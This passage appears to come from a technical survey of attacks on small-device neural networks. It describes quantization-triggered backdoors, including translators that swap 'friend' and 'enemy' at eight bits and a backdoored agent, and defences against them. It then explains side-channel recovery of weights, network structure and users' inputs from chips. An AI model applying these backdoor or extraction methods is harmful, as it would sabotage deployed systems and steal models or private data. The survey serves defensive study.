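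In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to translation models. They built English–Ukrainian translators that swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages. The translators never made the swap at full precision, but at eight bits one of them swapped 83% of the relevant terms. The attack also lowered ordinary translation quality at full precision by five or six points on a standard 100-point scale, which a buyer with strict quality checks might notice. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn.

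*AGENTQ* (2026) applies backdoors that appear only after quantization to agents, language models that operate other software. Directly copying the older attack made the quantized agent call its tools nearly five times when one call was enough, which could reveal the attack. The new version reduced this to 1.8 calls.

These models are far too large for microcontrollers. Even at four bits per weight, a model with a billion weights takes up 500 megabytes.

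### Defences and what they cost

The obvious defence is to test the model in the form that will run on the device. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024, and it works well when the misbehaviour needs no trigger and the tester knows what to look for. A security test of the quantized StarCoder would have exposed its misbehaviour immediately. A backdoor triggered by a secret white square is much harder to find, because the quantized network behaves normally until the square appears.

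A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion pushes some of them into neighbouring intervals, so the chip stores different integers. Ma and colleagues recommend this because it needs no training. However, the amount of noise has to be right. As they increased it, the backdoor's success rate fell, rose again and then fell along with the network's accuracy. They attribute the rise to moderate noise undoing the attacker's second round of training, which brings back the original backdoor even at full precision. In the 2025 GGUF study, the best amount of noise differed tenfold between two models.

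Changing the rounding rule is more precise. A method called EFRAP sets each weight to round up or down while limiting the change in each layer's output. The attacker's weight of 0.4162, or 41.62 steps, might then round to 41 instead of 42. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposes a simpler method, QVec, which measures how far rounding would move each weight and shifts the weight in the opposite direction before conversion. Rounding would raise 0.4162 by 0.0038, so lowering it by half that amount gives 0.4143, which rounds to 41 steps. Weights near the edge of their rounding interval cross it first, and those are often the weights the attacker moved furthest.

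The table gives their results for 8-bit ResNet18 networks on a dataset of small images in 200 classes. Accuracy is measured on clean images, and success is how often the trigger worked.

| Defence | Interval attack: accuracy | Interval attack: success | Hong and colleagues' attack: accuracy | Hong and colleagues' attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 98.0% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| Random noise | 61.9% | 28.0% | 59.2% | 4.9% |
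| EFRAP | 58.4% | 0.3% | 61.0% | 6.8% |
| QVec | 59.0% | 0.04% | 56.6% | 1.5% |

At eight bits, changing the rounding removes most of the danger and lowers accuracy by at most a few points. The attacks are harder to stop at four bits. Hong and colleagues' attack still succeeded 99.2% of the time on this network with noise added. On a MobileNetV2 network, EFRAP cut accuracy from 32.6% to 19.5%, and the interval attack still succeeded 38.6% of the time.

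The QVec results may be too favourable. Yang and colleagues say the method needs no examples of the trigger, but they choose the size of the shift by measuring how well it suppresses the attack, which a real defender couldn't do. In tests by Seo and colleagues, QVec also lowered language models' scores on a general-knowledge benchmark by between 5 and 11 points.

Seo and colleagues' defence keeps the quantized model and adds a small correction that restores the most important parts of the full-precision calculation. A compact version needs about 3.2% more memory. The defence also worked against a newer attack by Zhan and colleagues that defeats most earlier defences. That attack plants a few huge weights, which stretch the quantization scale until ordinary weights round to zero. Seo and colleagues tested their defence only on language models. On a microcontroller, the correction would probably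 need floating-point arithmetic, which is slow on many of these chips.

Quantizing with a method the attacker did not expect can also help. Dardini and colleagues built an attack for one 8-bit method, then quantized the models with a 4-bit method. The share of swapped terms fell from 86% to 5% in one translation model, but only from 84% to 46% in another. Microcontroller developers have less freedom to change methods because the interpreter on the chip determines the format.

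Trusted conversion, in which the developer converts the model in-house with a verified tool and signs the result, would stop attacks that plant a backdoor by altering the quantization software. Yang and colleagues describe two recent examples, QURA and LLMQuA. Trusted conversion wouldn't stop the attack on TensorFlow Lite, because correct conversion activates that backdoor. The developer therefore has to trust whoever trained the model as well as whoever converted it.

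Retraining the whole network before quantization is the most thorough remedy. Hong and colleagues found that a small part of the training data was enough to remove their backdoor, though someone who downloaded a finished model may not have that data. Retraining only the last layer, a common shortcut for adapting a network to a new task, isn't enough. After such retraining, a network that Hong and colleagues had sabotaged to lose accuracy when quantized still dropped from about 74% accuracy to between 20% and 24%.

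Every quantization backdoor reported in these studies was in a model that researchers had built. This is only weak evidence that no others exist, because in 2024 Egashira and colleagues found that sharing sites such as Hugging Face did not thoroughly test quantized versions of models. But an attacker has little reason to use a quantization backdoor if the victim doesn't scan models, since an ordinary backdoor is easier to build and usually survives quantization.

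## Recovering weights from a microcontroller's power use and electromagnetic emissions

Attacks that alter a network's inputs work best when the attacker has its actual weights, and a competitor may want those weights too. If the maker has switched on the chip's read protection, nobody can simply copy the model from flash memory. But the processor still fetches and multiplies the weights whenever the network runs, and an attacker who records its power use or electromagnetic emissions can infer the weights from those recordings.

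In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered the structure and weights of several networks from the electromagnetic emissions of two microcontrollers, a simple 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They assumed an attacker who owns a copy of the device, knows the inputs and records the emissions without disturbing the chip. The software had no protection against such measurements. They opened the chips' packages to get a cleaner signal, though they expected a better antenna would make this unnecessary.

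Microcontrollers are the easiest targets for this kind of attack. They carry out one operation after another, whereas accelerators do many at once, so the signals overlap (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, *AI Attacks AI*, 2025).

### Reading the structure from a recording

A trace is a recording of the signal over time. An attacker can first use it to identify the activation function, the adjustment a layer makes to each sum. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Sigmoid and tanh squeeze each sum into a fixed range, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. The last three need exponentials, which are slow to calculate.

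Batina and colleagues recorded each activation function 2,000 times on the 8-bit chip. Softmax took about 136 times as long as ReLU on average. Sigmoid and tanh had nearly the same average, but tanh's fastest run took a third as long as sigmoid's. Tanh's running times were also more symmetrical for positive and negative inputs, so an attacker who plots time against input can tell tanh from sigmoid.

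An attacker can find the number of neurons in a layer by counting repeated patterns in the trace. Each neuron appears as a row of similar bumps, one for each multiplication, followed by a different shape for the activation function. In one of the networks, a pattern of 20 multiplications followed by ReLU occurred 50 times in a row, so that layer had 50 neurons and the layer before it had 20.

The boundary between layers is harder to see in the trace, because neurons on both sides look alike. For each neuron, Batina and colleagues tested whether it receives the same inputs as the neurons before it, which would put it in their layer, or receives their outputs, which would put it in the next layer. The correct explanation predicts the trace better.

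### One multiplication, step by step

The attack on the weights depends on how a microcontroller moves numbers. Before each instruction, the wires that carry data all return to 0. When the next number arrives, each 1 in its binary form raises the voltage on one wire, which draws a little current. A number with six 1s therefore produces a slightly stronger signal than a number with three.

In the earlier example, the chip stores the weight 0.4237 as 14. Subtracting the zero point, −28, gives 42, so the chip multiplies each input by 42. The attacker doesn't know this number, but can feed in known inputs and calculate the product for each possible multiplier. For an input of 3, a multiplier of 42 gives 126, which is 1111110 in binary and has six 1s, while a multiplier of 43 gives 129, which is 10000001 and has two.

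The table shows the predicted number of 1s for four inputs and four candidates. The signal strengths are invented for the example.

| Known input | Candidate 21 | Candidate 41 | Candidate 42 | Candidate 43 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 13.1 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12.2 |
| 73 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 14.4 |
| Correlation with signal | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | −0.35 | |

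The bottom row is the Pearson correlation between the predictions h and the measurements t, where h̄ and t̄ are their averages:

ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Candidate 41 scores fairly well only because there are just four measurements. With thousands of measurements, most wrong candidates score much lower than the correct one, even when the signal is noisy.

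The stored weight has eight bits, so the attacker has only 256 values to try. A 3×3 filter, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image, has nine weights, which gives 256^9, or about 5 × 10^21, possible settings. But the attacker can recover the weights one at a time, which takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 comparisons.

The example also shows why one multiplication may not be enough to identify the weight. Candidates 21, 42 and 84 do equally well, because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. The attacker can tell the three apart at the next step, when the chip adds the product to a running sum. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic comparison of 27 physical attacks on neural networks, recommends predicting how many bits of that sum change.

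The weight's sign can cause a similar problem. In the usual 16-bit format, negating any of the four products for candidate 42 changes the number of 1s from n to 16 − n, so the candidate −42 has a correlation of −0.99. An attacker can't tell 42 from −42 by the size of the correlation alone, but can use the correlation's sign if they know that more 1s make the signal stronger.

### From one weight to a whole network

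Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, and use them to recover the second layer's weights. They can repeat this for each later layer. Batina and colleagues could reuse the same traces for later layers, and the work grew in proportion to the size of the network.

Most of their networks used 32-bit floating-point weights, which have about four billion possible values. To narrow the search, they tried only values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, or looked only for the most significant bits. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Such small errors often had little effect on accuracy. A copied network for handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, classified 98.15% of images correctly, compared with 98.16% for the original.

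The test closest to a TinyML product used CMSIS-NN, Arm's library for running neural networks on its microcontrollers, with 8-bit numbers. The copy classified 78.11% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 78.47% for the original. Finding a weight took about 50,000 traces when the chip stored the multiplication result in a wide format, and about 10,000 when it first converted the result to eight bits. Batina and colleagues used about 1,000 in their floating-point experiments on the 8-bit chip. Quantization makes candidate weights quick to check, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of traces needed.

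Optimized code can make weights even harder to recover. On newer chips such as the Cortex-M4, CMSIS-NN uses instructions that multiply two pairs of numbers at once and add both products to the running sum. Neither product appears separately, so the attacker has to guess two weights together from 65,536 candidates, or find a way to set one of the two inputs to zero. The Cortex-M3 in the 2019 study lacks these instructions. Gupta and colleagues also note that the study didn't try to recover settings such as a filter's size or how far it moves at each step.

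### Number formats and the timing of ReLU

An attacker may not need thousands of traces if the software's running time depends on the data. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) recovers weights from timing and from patterns visible in individual power traces, and compares three number formats.

The attack on integer weights relied on ReLU taking a different time for negative and positive sums. Suppose a neuron has a bias (a constant added to the sum) of 108. The attacker sets every input but one to zero and raises the remaining input step by step. If the sum turns negative just after the input passes 36, the weight must be −3, since 108 − 3 × 36 = 0. If it turns negative at 16, the weight is −7.

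The attacker doesn't know the bias at first, but usually only one value fits the turning points of all the weights. A positive weight never makes this sum negative, so to find a positive weight, the attacker first uses an input with a known negative weight to push the sum below zero, then looks for the point where the sum becomes positive again.

Floating-point weights leaked through the time it took to multiply them. None of the three chips had floating-point hardware, so software did the multiplication, and its running time depended on the digits of both the weight and the input. On the 8-bit chip, each weight produced its own pattern of running times across the inputs. In binary networks, where every weight is 1 or −1, multiplying by −1 took an extra step, so the attacker could read all of a neuron's weights from one run.

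Maji and colleagues tested all three formats on a two-layer network for handwritten digits. They recovered floating-point weights with an error below 1%, and integer and binary weights exactly. The integer weights were 4-bit, which are easier to identify than 8-bit ones. They also switched off the chips' other functions, such as serial communication, and used a signal that marked the start and end of each calculation.

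### Accumulated errors and what the attacker must know

Errors matter more in deep networks, because a small error in one layer's extracted weights also makes the attacker's inputs to the next layer slightly wrong. Horváth and colleagues simulated extraction errors by adding random noise to the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10. MobileNet, a compact design meant for small devices, stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the correlation between the original and extracted weights exceeded 0.9994.

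Horváth and colleagues conclude that current methods can't copy MobileNet accurately, because the best extraction so far reached 99.75%. That figure may come from the average weight error of 0.0025 that Batina and colleagues reported. If so, the comparison is rough, because an average error isn't a correlation. The simulation is also weak evidence about 8-bit weights, because an attacker who picks the right integer has made no error, so small inaccuracies don't build up from layer to layer. Horváth and colleagues expect 8-bit floating-point formats to reduce the problem by narrowing the search.

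Exact recovery now extends beyond small integers, at least for single weights. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a first-layer floating-point weight on a Cortex-M4. They built statistical profiles of the chip's power use from networks with random weights, then matched the target's power traces to those profiles.

Horváth and colleagues found that most weight-extraction studies demonstrated their method on a single 3×3 filter. Recovering a whole commercial network is a much larger job, since current networks can have millions of weights. Horváth and colleagues describe the usual attacker as someone who can get close to an unprotected device, record its signals and practise on an identical one. To recover weights, this attacker also needs the exact inputs and the network's structure.

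Someone who buys two doorbells meets the first set of conditions, unless the maker has added defences. Knowing the exact inputs is harder, because the attacker needs the pixel values that reach the network, not just the scene in front of the lens. The camera connection that Huckelberry and colleagues used for their queries would be one way to get those values.

An attacker can recover a network's structure from the trace, but most methods assume a common design with square filters and one of four activation functions. When Horváth and colleagues recorded a 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter on an accelerator, the traces were almost identical, with only a slight difference in timing. An attacker who assumed square filters would have mistaken the 1×4 filter for a 2×2 one.

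Batina, Maji and Fillo, each working with colleagues, all performed their extractions on test boards running networks they had loaded themselves. A real thief would probably try to bypass the read protection first, since that yields every weight at once. Other researchers recover weights by causing faults instead of measuring emissions.

### Private data without the weights

Some attackers may be more interested in the user's private information than in the model. If a medical device classifies a scan, its emissions might reveal which disease it found. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called ScaAR that looks for this kind of information rather than the weights.

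The attacker runs pictures of known classes through a similar device and records one electromagnetic trace for each. They then train a second neural network to predict the class from the trace. After that, they need only a single trace recorded near the victim's device to make a prediction. The attacker doesn't need to know the target network's structure or how its software works.

Liu and colleagues tested ScaAR on a Raspberry Pi 3 and on a neural-network accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They collected 10,000 to 13,000 traces per test and used 90% of them for training. Each dataset had ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

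| Device | Target network | Pictures | Target's own accuracy | Input class inferred | Output class inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% | 92.7% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | Digits | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| FPGA | Small convolutional network | Digits | 98.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| FPGA | Five-layer network without convolutions | Digits | 84.2% | 45.6% | 44.9% |
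| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Ten ImageNet classes | 58.1% | 64.5% | not reported |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% | not reported |

Two checks support the FPGA results. When Liu and colleagues removed the measuring equipment and set it up again, accuracy on the small convolutional network fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. The attack also failed when that network was untrained, which suggests that the signal comes from the trained network's calculations, not just from the picture moving through the chip.

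The Raspberry Pi result is harder to explain. ScaAR identified the class far more often than the target network did, after training on only about 9,000 noisy traces. Even a network trained only on 9,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures would normally score below 96%. Something besides the picture may have helped, such as the order in which the researchers recorded the classes. They report no test on the Pi with an untrained network.

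Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who hides an antenna near a locked phone, but they didn't test a phone or a microcontroller. In a pilot test on a Raspberry Pi 5, the length of the trace showed how many tokens, or word fragments, a small language model had produced. They could also distinguish statistically between two tokens, "H" and "Sad", but this is far from reading a conversation. They slowed the Pi's processor to suit their oscilloscope, and each device ran only one neural-network task at a time.

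*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses power traces from microcontrollers running networks with mostly 8-bit weights to infer whether a particular picture was in the training data.

### Masking, shuffling and their cost

Code that always takes the same time to run prevents timing attacks. Maji and colleagues wrote a version of ReLU that runs in constant time, and replaced floating-point weights with fixed-point ones. Twenty-five multiplications and additions then took 25% longer on the 8-bit chip. On the two 32-bit chips they took far less time, because integer arithmetic replaced slow floating-point arithmetic done in software. The weights also needed a quarter less memory.

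Adding random delays is less reliable. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) shows that an attacker who has profiled the running times can still attack activation functions protected this way.

Constant running time doesn't stop correlation analysis. Maji and colleagues could still find a weight's sign from the top byte of each product and its size from the bottom byte. Masking addresses this by having the chip split each weight into two random shares that add up to it, with new shares for every run.

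For instance, the chip might split a weight of 42 into 200 and 98, whose sum, 298, becomes 42 when eight-bit arithmetic wraps round at 256. For an input of 3, the chip calculates 600 and 294, and their sum, 894, wraps round to 126, the same as 3 × 42. (Real code would use wider numbers, so that larger products fit.) The next run might use 17 and 25. The number of 1s in either product now varies at random, so it no longer reveals the weight. An attacker can still combine the signals from both shares, but that takes many more measurements, and a third share makes the attack harder still.

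Masking takes a lot of computation for a small chip. If the inputs are also secret, the chip has to multiply every share of the input by every share of the weight, which takes four multiplications with two shares and nine with three. *Double Strike* (2026) describes the overhead of masking as quadratic. ReLU is also hard to mask, because the sign of a sum depends on both shares together and the chip must not combine them to check it. Batina and colleagues add that generating the random numbers takes significant resources.

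MACPruning, a defence with lower overhead, skips part of the calculation. This misaligns the traces but makes the answer approximate. *Double Strike* presents an attack that breaks this defence.

Shuffling changes the order of the calculations but not their values. A neuron can add up its products in any order, and a layer can calculate its neurons in any order, so the chip picks a new random order for each run. If a neuron has 20 weights, the chip uses the one the attacker wants at a given moment in only about one run out of 20. The correlation falls to about a twentieth of its original value, so the attacker needs roughly 400 times as many traces. Adding together the signals from all 20 moments reduces this to about 20 times as many, so shuffling slows the attack but doesn't stop an attacker who can collect enough traces.

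Shuffling needs no extra multiplications, but the chip has to create a new order each time, and that step can leak. The usual method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, goes through a list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. The software chooses it by dividing a random number by the number of entries left and taking the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) identifies a leak in this remainder calculation. An attacker who learns the order can rearrange the traces and continue as if there were no shuffling.

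*BlackJack* therefore moves the shuffling into hardware, which protects new chips but not those already in products. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) instead proposes a version of the Fisher–Yates algorithm that resists side-channel attacks.

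## Recovering a network's structure from Google's Edge TPU

An AI accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, so the signal from any one weight is much harder to pick out than on a microcontroller. But the overall signal still changes from layer to layer, and *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used these changes to work out the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU.

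The Edge TPU is a small chip built only to run neural networks. Google advertises that it can perform four trillion operations a second using two watts. The chip is used in Google's Coral line of boards and plug-in modules, and it runs only networks quantized to eight bits. Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University attacked an Edge TPU on a Coral Dev Board, a single-board computer.

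### Why a closed accelerator is harder to attack

Correlation analysis requires the attacker to know what the chip calculates and in what order. Microcontroller makers publish their instruction sets, but Google has not disclosed the Edge TPU's internal design or its instructions. Anyone can use Google's compiler to convert a TensorFlow Lite file for the chip, but how the compiler rearranges the network is secret.

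Parallel arithmetic makes the attacker's job even harder. The chip's advertised speed is consistent with a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers, which would do 4,096 multiplications at once. Treff, Tiemann and colleagues had already encountered this problem on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator, in *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators* (2021). They recovered a network's structure with an oscilloscope that cost less than $500, but had not yet recovered any weights because they couldn't tell individual operations apart.

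Many earlier attacks identified a network's structure with a classifier trained on recordings of known networks. That fails if the victim's design was not among them. Kurian and colleagues ran candidate layers on the chip itself and compared the recordings with the victim's, so they didn't have to predict the chip's signals, learn them in advance, or know how the chip works inside.

### One layer at a time

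The researchers removed the board's fan and heat sink and scanned the chip's surface for the spot with the strongest signal. They then recorded the signal while the unknown network processed a random input. The recorded trace began with a quiet stretch, during which the input was converted to 8-bit integers. They cut this stretch so that the trace started with the first layer.

Next they listed the possible settings, or hyperparameters, for the first layer. For a convolutional layer, these include the number and size of the filters, the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) and the padding (whether the layer adds a border to the picture).

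| Layer type | What can vary | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 numbers of filters, 6 filter sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (a separate filter for each channel) | 6 filter sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling (shrinks the picture by keeping one value per block) | 6 block sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, maximum or average | 48 |
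| Fully connected | 1,000 numbers of neurons, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

For each candidate first layer, the researchers built a network that began with that layer, ran it on the Edge TPU and recorded the emissions as a template. The template that best matched the start of the victim's trace gave the first layer's settings. They then built new templates that all began with this first layer and differed only in the second, and repeated the process until they reached the end of the trace.

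The earlier layers have to be right because a layer's signal depends on how much data reaches it. Suppose two networks have identical pooling layers, but the layer before has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. The second network's pooling layer then processes four times as many numbers, so its trace looks quite different.

A classifier trained in advance would therefore need examples of every possible second layer after every possible first layer, which is 5,528², or about 31 million combinations. For a network with 28 layers, there are around 10^105 combinations. Recovering the layers one at a time takes 28 × 5,528 recordings, or about 155,000. This method also works on designs the attacker has never seen, because a new design is usually a new sequence of familiar layers.

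### Finding the best match

Suppose the victim's trace has six measurements: 2, 1, 6, 3, 7, 2. The attacker has two templates, A (5, 2, 6) and B (5, 6, 2), and doesn't know where in the trace the layer begins. They slide each template along the trace and calculate the Pearson correlation at every position.

| Template | Starting at 1st measurement | At 2nd | At 3rd | At 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
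| A | 0.82 | −0.80 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | −1.00 | 0.35 | −0.85 | 0.82 |

The correlation is highest for template A at the third measurement, where the trace values are 6, 3, 7. Each is one more than the template's value, but a constant difference doesn't affect the correlation. The match reveals both the layer's settings and its starting point. In the real attack, a layer covers thousands of measurements, so a wrong template is much less likely to score well by chance.

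The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the templates use different ones. They still match because a layer's settings determine the number and timing of the chip's calculations, which affect the trace more than the weights' values do.

### Networks that branch

In many modern networks, a layer's output skips ahead and joins the output of a later layer. An "add" layer sums the two outputs, while a "concatenate" layer places them side by side. Both leave a recognisable pattern in the trace, but the pattern doesn't show which earlier layer's output skipped ahead.

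Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify which earlier layers feed an add layer. They set the weights of one earlier layer at a time to zero, and the add layer's signal weakened when that layer was one of its inputs. An attacker would have to do this to the victim's network, perhaps by causing faults in the chip, and the study didn't cover that step. The method doesn't work for concatenate layers, because zeroing their inputs made no visible difference. However, a wrong guess about a connection doesn't interfere with recognizing later layers.

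### The 99.91% figure

The researchers tested the attack on 18 networks of 28 to 242 layers, all prepared for the Edge TPU. These included image classifiers such as MobileNet, Inception and ResNet-50, and networks for finding objects or tracking people's poses. The attack recovered every setting in 14 of the networks and between 99.4% and 99.7% of the settings in the other four, for an average of 99.91% across all 18. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that had 965.

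This average assumes that the attacker has correctly guessed the inputs of every add and concatenate layer. Seventeen of the 18 networks branch, and most contain concatenate layers, so a real attacker could identify every layer without knowing all the connections between them. That could matter a lot for a new design, but it hardly matters for a well-known one like ResNet-50, because anyone who recognises it can look up its connections.

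The published list of candidates also can't be the full list used in these tests. It contains no 1×1 filters, which make up nearly half the layers of MobileNet V1, and no long, narrow filters, which Inception V3 uses, yet both networks have scores of 100%. Kurian and colleagues say the list can be extended, so they presumably extended it for these tests. A longer list adds templates for every layer and creates more chances to confuse similar ones, such as the 1×4 and 2×2 filters described earlier.

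With the published list, each layer takes about three hours, nearly all of it spent recording templates. A 28-layer network would take three and a half days and the 242-layer one about a month. An attacker could save time by trying likely layers first. For example, a network never begins with a pooling layer, so the attacker would not need to try one there. The equipment included a professional probe on a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope and a device that detects a pattern in the signal and starts the recording. The equipment cost many thousands of dollars, according to CISO2CISO, a security news site.

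The set-up also made the attack easier than it might be on a finished product. The researchers could load any network onto the board, and one of its pins signalled when each run began. According to NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, the attacker needs a second device with the same specifications. One is easy to buy, but small differences between the two chips could make the match worse.

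### What a thief still has to do

The attack recovers a network's layer settings with 99.91% accuracy, but it doesn't recover the weights. The press release describes this result as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy, but a network with the right structure and random weights does no better than guessing.

To get a working copy, the thief has to train a network with the same structure. This takes suitable data, which may be what made the original valuable. The thief could instead train on the device's outputs, as Huckelberry and colleagues did with their substitutes. Knowing the structure should make the copy closer to the original, but it won't be exact.

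Losing the structure alone does little harm to a company that trains a standard MobileNet on its own pictures, because the design is public and only the weights are secret. It does more harm to a company that has spent months searching for a faster design. A thief who wants the weights also needs the structure first.

Copying the whole model directly may be easier, because the Coral board doesn't encrypt its memory, as Claburn reported in The Register in December 2024.

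### Weights from edge GPUs

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Both contain GPUs and are used in products such as cameras and drones. The attacker knows the network's structure and inputs, can open the device and has an identical one to practise on.

A GPU can't calculate a whole convolution in one step, so it builds up the result as a series of partial sums. Each new sum depends on the previous one and a few more weights. The researchers disassembled Nvidia's software to find out which weights go into which sum. They then guessed the next weight, calculated how many bits would change when the new sum replaced the old one, and correlated these predictions with the traces, much as attackers do with microcontrollers.

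The target was EfficientNet-B0, a standard image network, with random weights in place of trained ones.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | About 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

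Recovering the 8-bit weights took far fewer traces, but the attack got further into the 16-bit network. On the Jetson Nano, each partial sum brings in one new 16-bit weight, so the researchers only had to try the roughly 35,000 values between −5 and 5. The Orin Nano has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products, so the attacker has to guess four weights together from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

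In the first layer, the attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. In deeper layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, which are harder to control. ReLU turns many of them into zeros, so an attacker could record many more traces and keep those where the right inputs are zero, but the researchers didn't test this.

After the recording, recovering each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computing, so a whole network of five million weights would take about 57 years on one machine. The work divides easily among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues consider it affordable for a well-funded company or a state.

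Several of the same researchers have since attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs built to multiply matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 8-bit weights in the first layer of a small network. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs. BarraCUDA predicted the signal of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all the threads that share a weight, so some of that noise becomes useful signal.

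*Kraken* gives two averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts them with millions for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was about 300,000, so the improvement may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The clearest gain came from combining measurements from several moments when the chip used the same weight. With three moments, recovering one weight took about 10,000 traces.

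The researchers also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran a small language model. The card's emissions still leaked information a metre away, through a pane of glass. The test was exploratory and fell far short of stealing a model, but it suggests that an attacker may not always have to open the case.

### Pictures from the Edge TPU

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an attack on the user's data that reconstructs the images an Edge TPU is processing from its electromagnetic emissions. As with ScaAR, the attacker first needs traces recorded for known inputs. But here a generative neural network turns a new trace into an image instead of only identifying the image's class, so the attack could expose a face or a medical scan that the attacker had never seen. It worked on several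 network architectures.

Each attack assumes something different about the attacker.

| | Kurian and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues | Pankner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Google Edge TPU | GPUs in two Nvidia Jetson boards | Google Edge TPU |
| What the attacker gets | Layer settings | Weights in the first one or two layers | Input images |
| What the attacker must know beforehand | The software that runs the network | The structure and the exact inputs | How traces relate to known images |
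| Access | A probe on the chip, and freedom to run other networks on it or on an identical one | An opened device, an identical one for practice, and control of the inputs if weights are 8-bit | A probe near the chip while the victim uses it |

None of these studies extracted a network's structure, weights and inputs all from the same chip. An attacker who wants the model can buy the product and measure it at home for a month, but one who wants a user's images has to get a probe close to that user's device while it is running.

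Language models on small devices can also leak their users' words. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, measured a Raspberry Pi 5 running a billion-parameter model on its CPU. In 97.2% of cases, they could tell which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the model had just produced. When a word was missing from the training traces, it was among their top 100 guesses, out of a vocabulary of 128,000, about two-thirds of the time. However, the main test was easy because every prompt had the same wording, the sensitive word always came second in the answer, and the CPU ran at a fixed speed.

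### Responses and defences

Kurian and colleagues told Google about the Edge TPU attack and thanked several of its employees for feedback. Google declined to comment on the record, according to Claburn. Nvidia acknowledged the Jetson findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage, but this advice is little help to a company whose customers take the device home.

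*TPUXtract* suggests hiding a network's structure by adding dummy operations at random points, changing the order of the layers where possible, or running other work on the chip at the same time. All three would disturb the match between trace and template. The researchers didn't test them, and their attack used only one trace of the victim. An attacker who recorded many traces could look for the parts that stay the same.

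*BarraCUDA* recommends protecting weights with shielding, added noise, masking and shuffling. The last two require control over individual calculations, which the Edge TPU doesn't give developers. It can't even follow an if–else instruction. As a defence that works within these limits, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, train several versions of each layer with different weights, so that any combination of versions works. The device then picks a version of each layer at random for every run.

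The chip can't choose between versions directly, so it uses multiplication to select one. With three versions X, Y and Z, the device creates a list such as (0, 1, 0) and calculates 0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z, which leaves Y. For convolutional layers, the compiler requires fixed weights, so the chip must run every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

The researchers measured the leak with a standard test, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs:

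t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ is the average signal in each group, σ² its variance and N the number of traces. A t score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions increases the variance but leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, so t falls.

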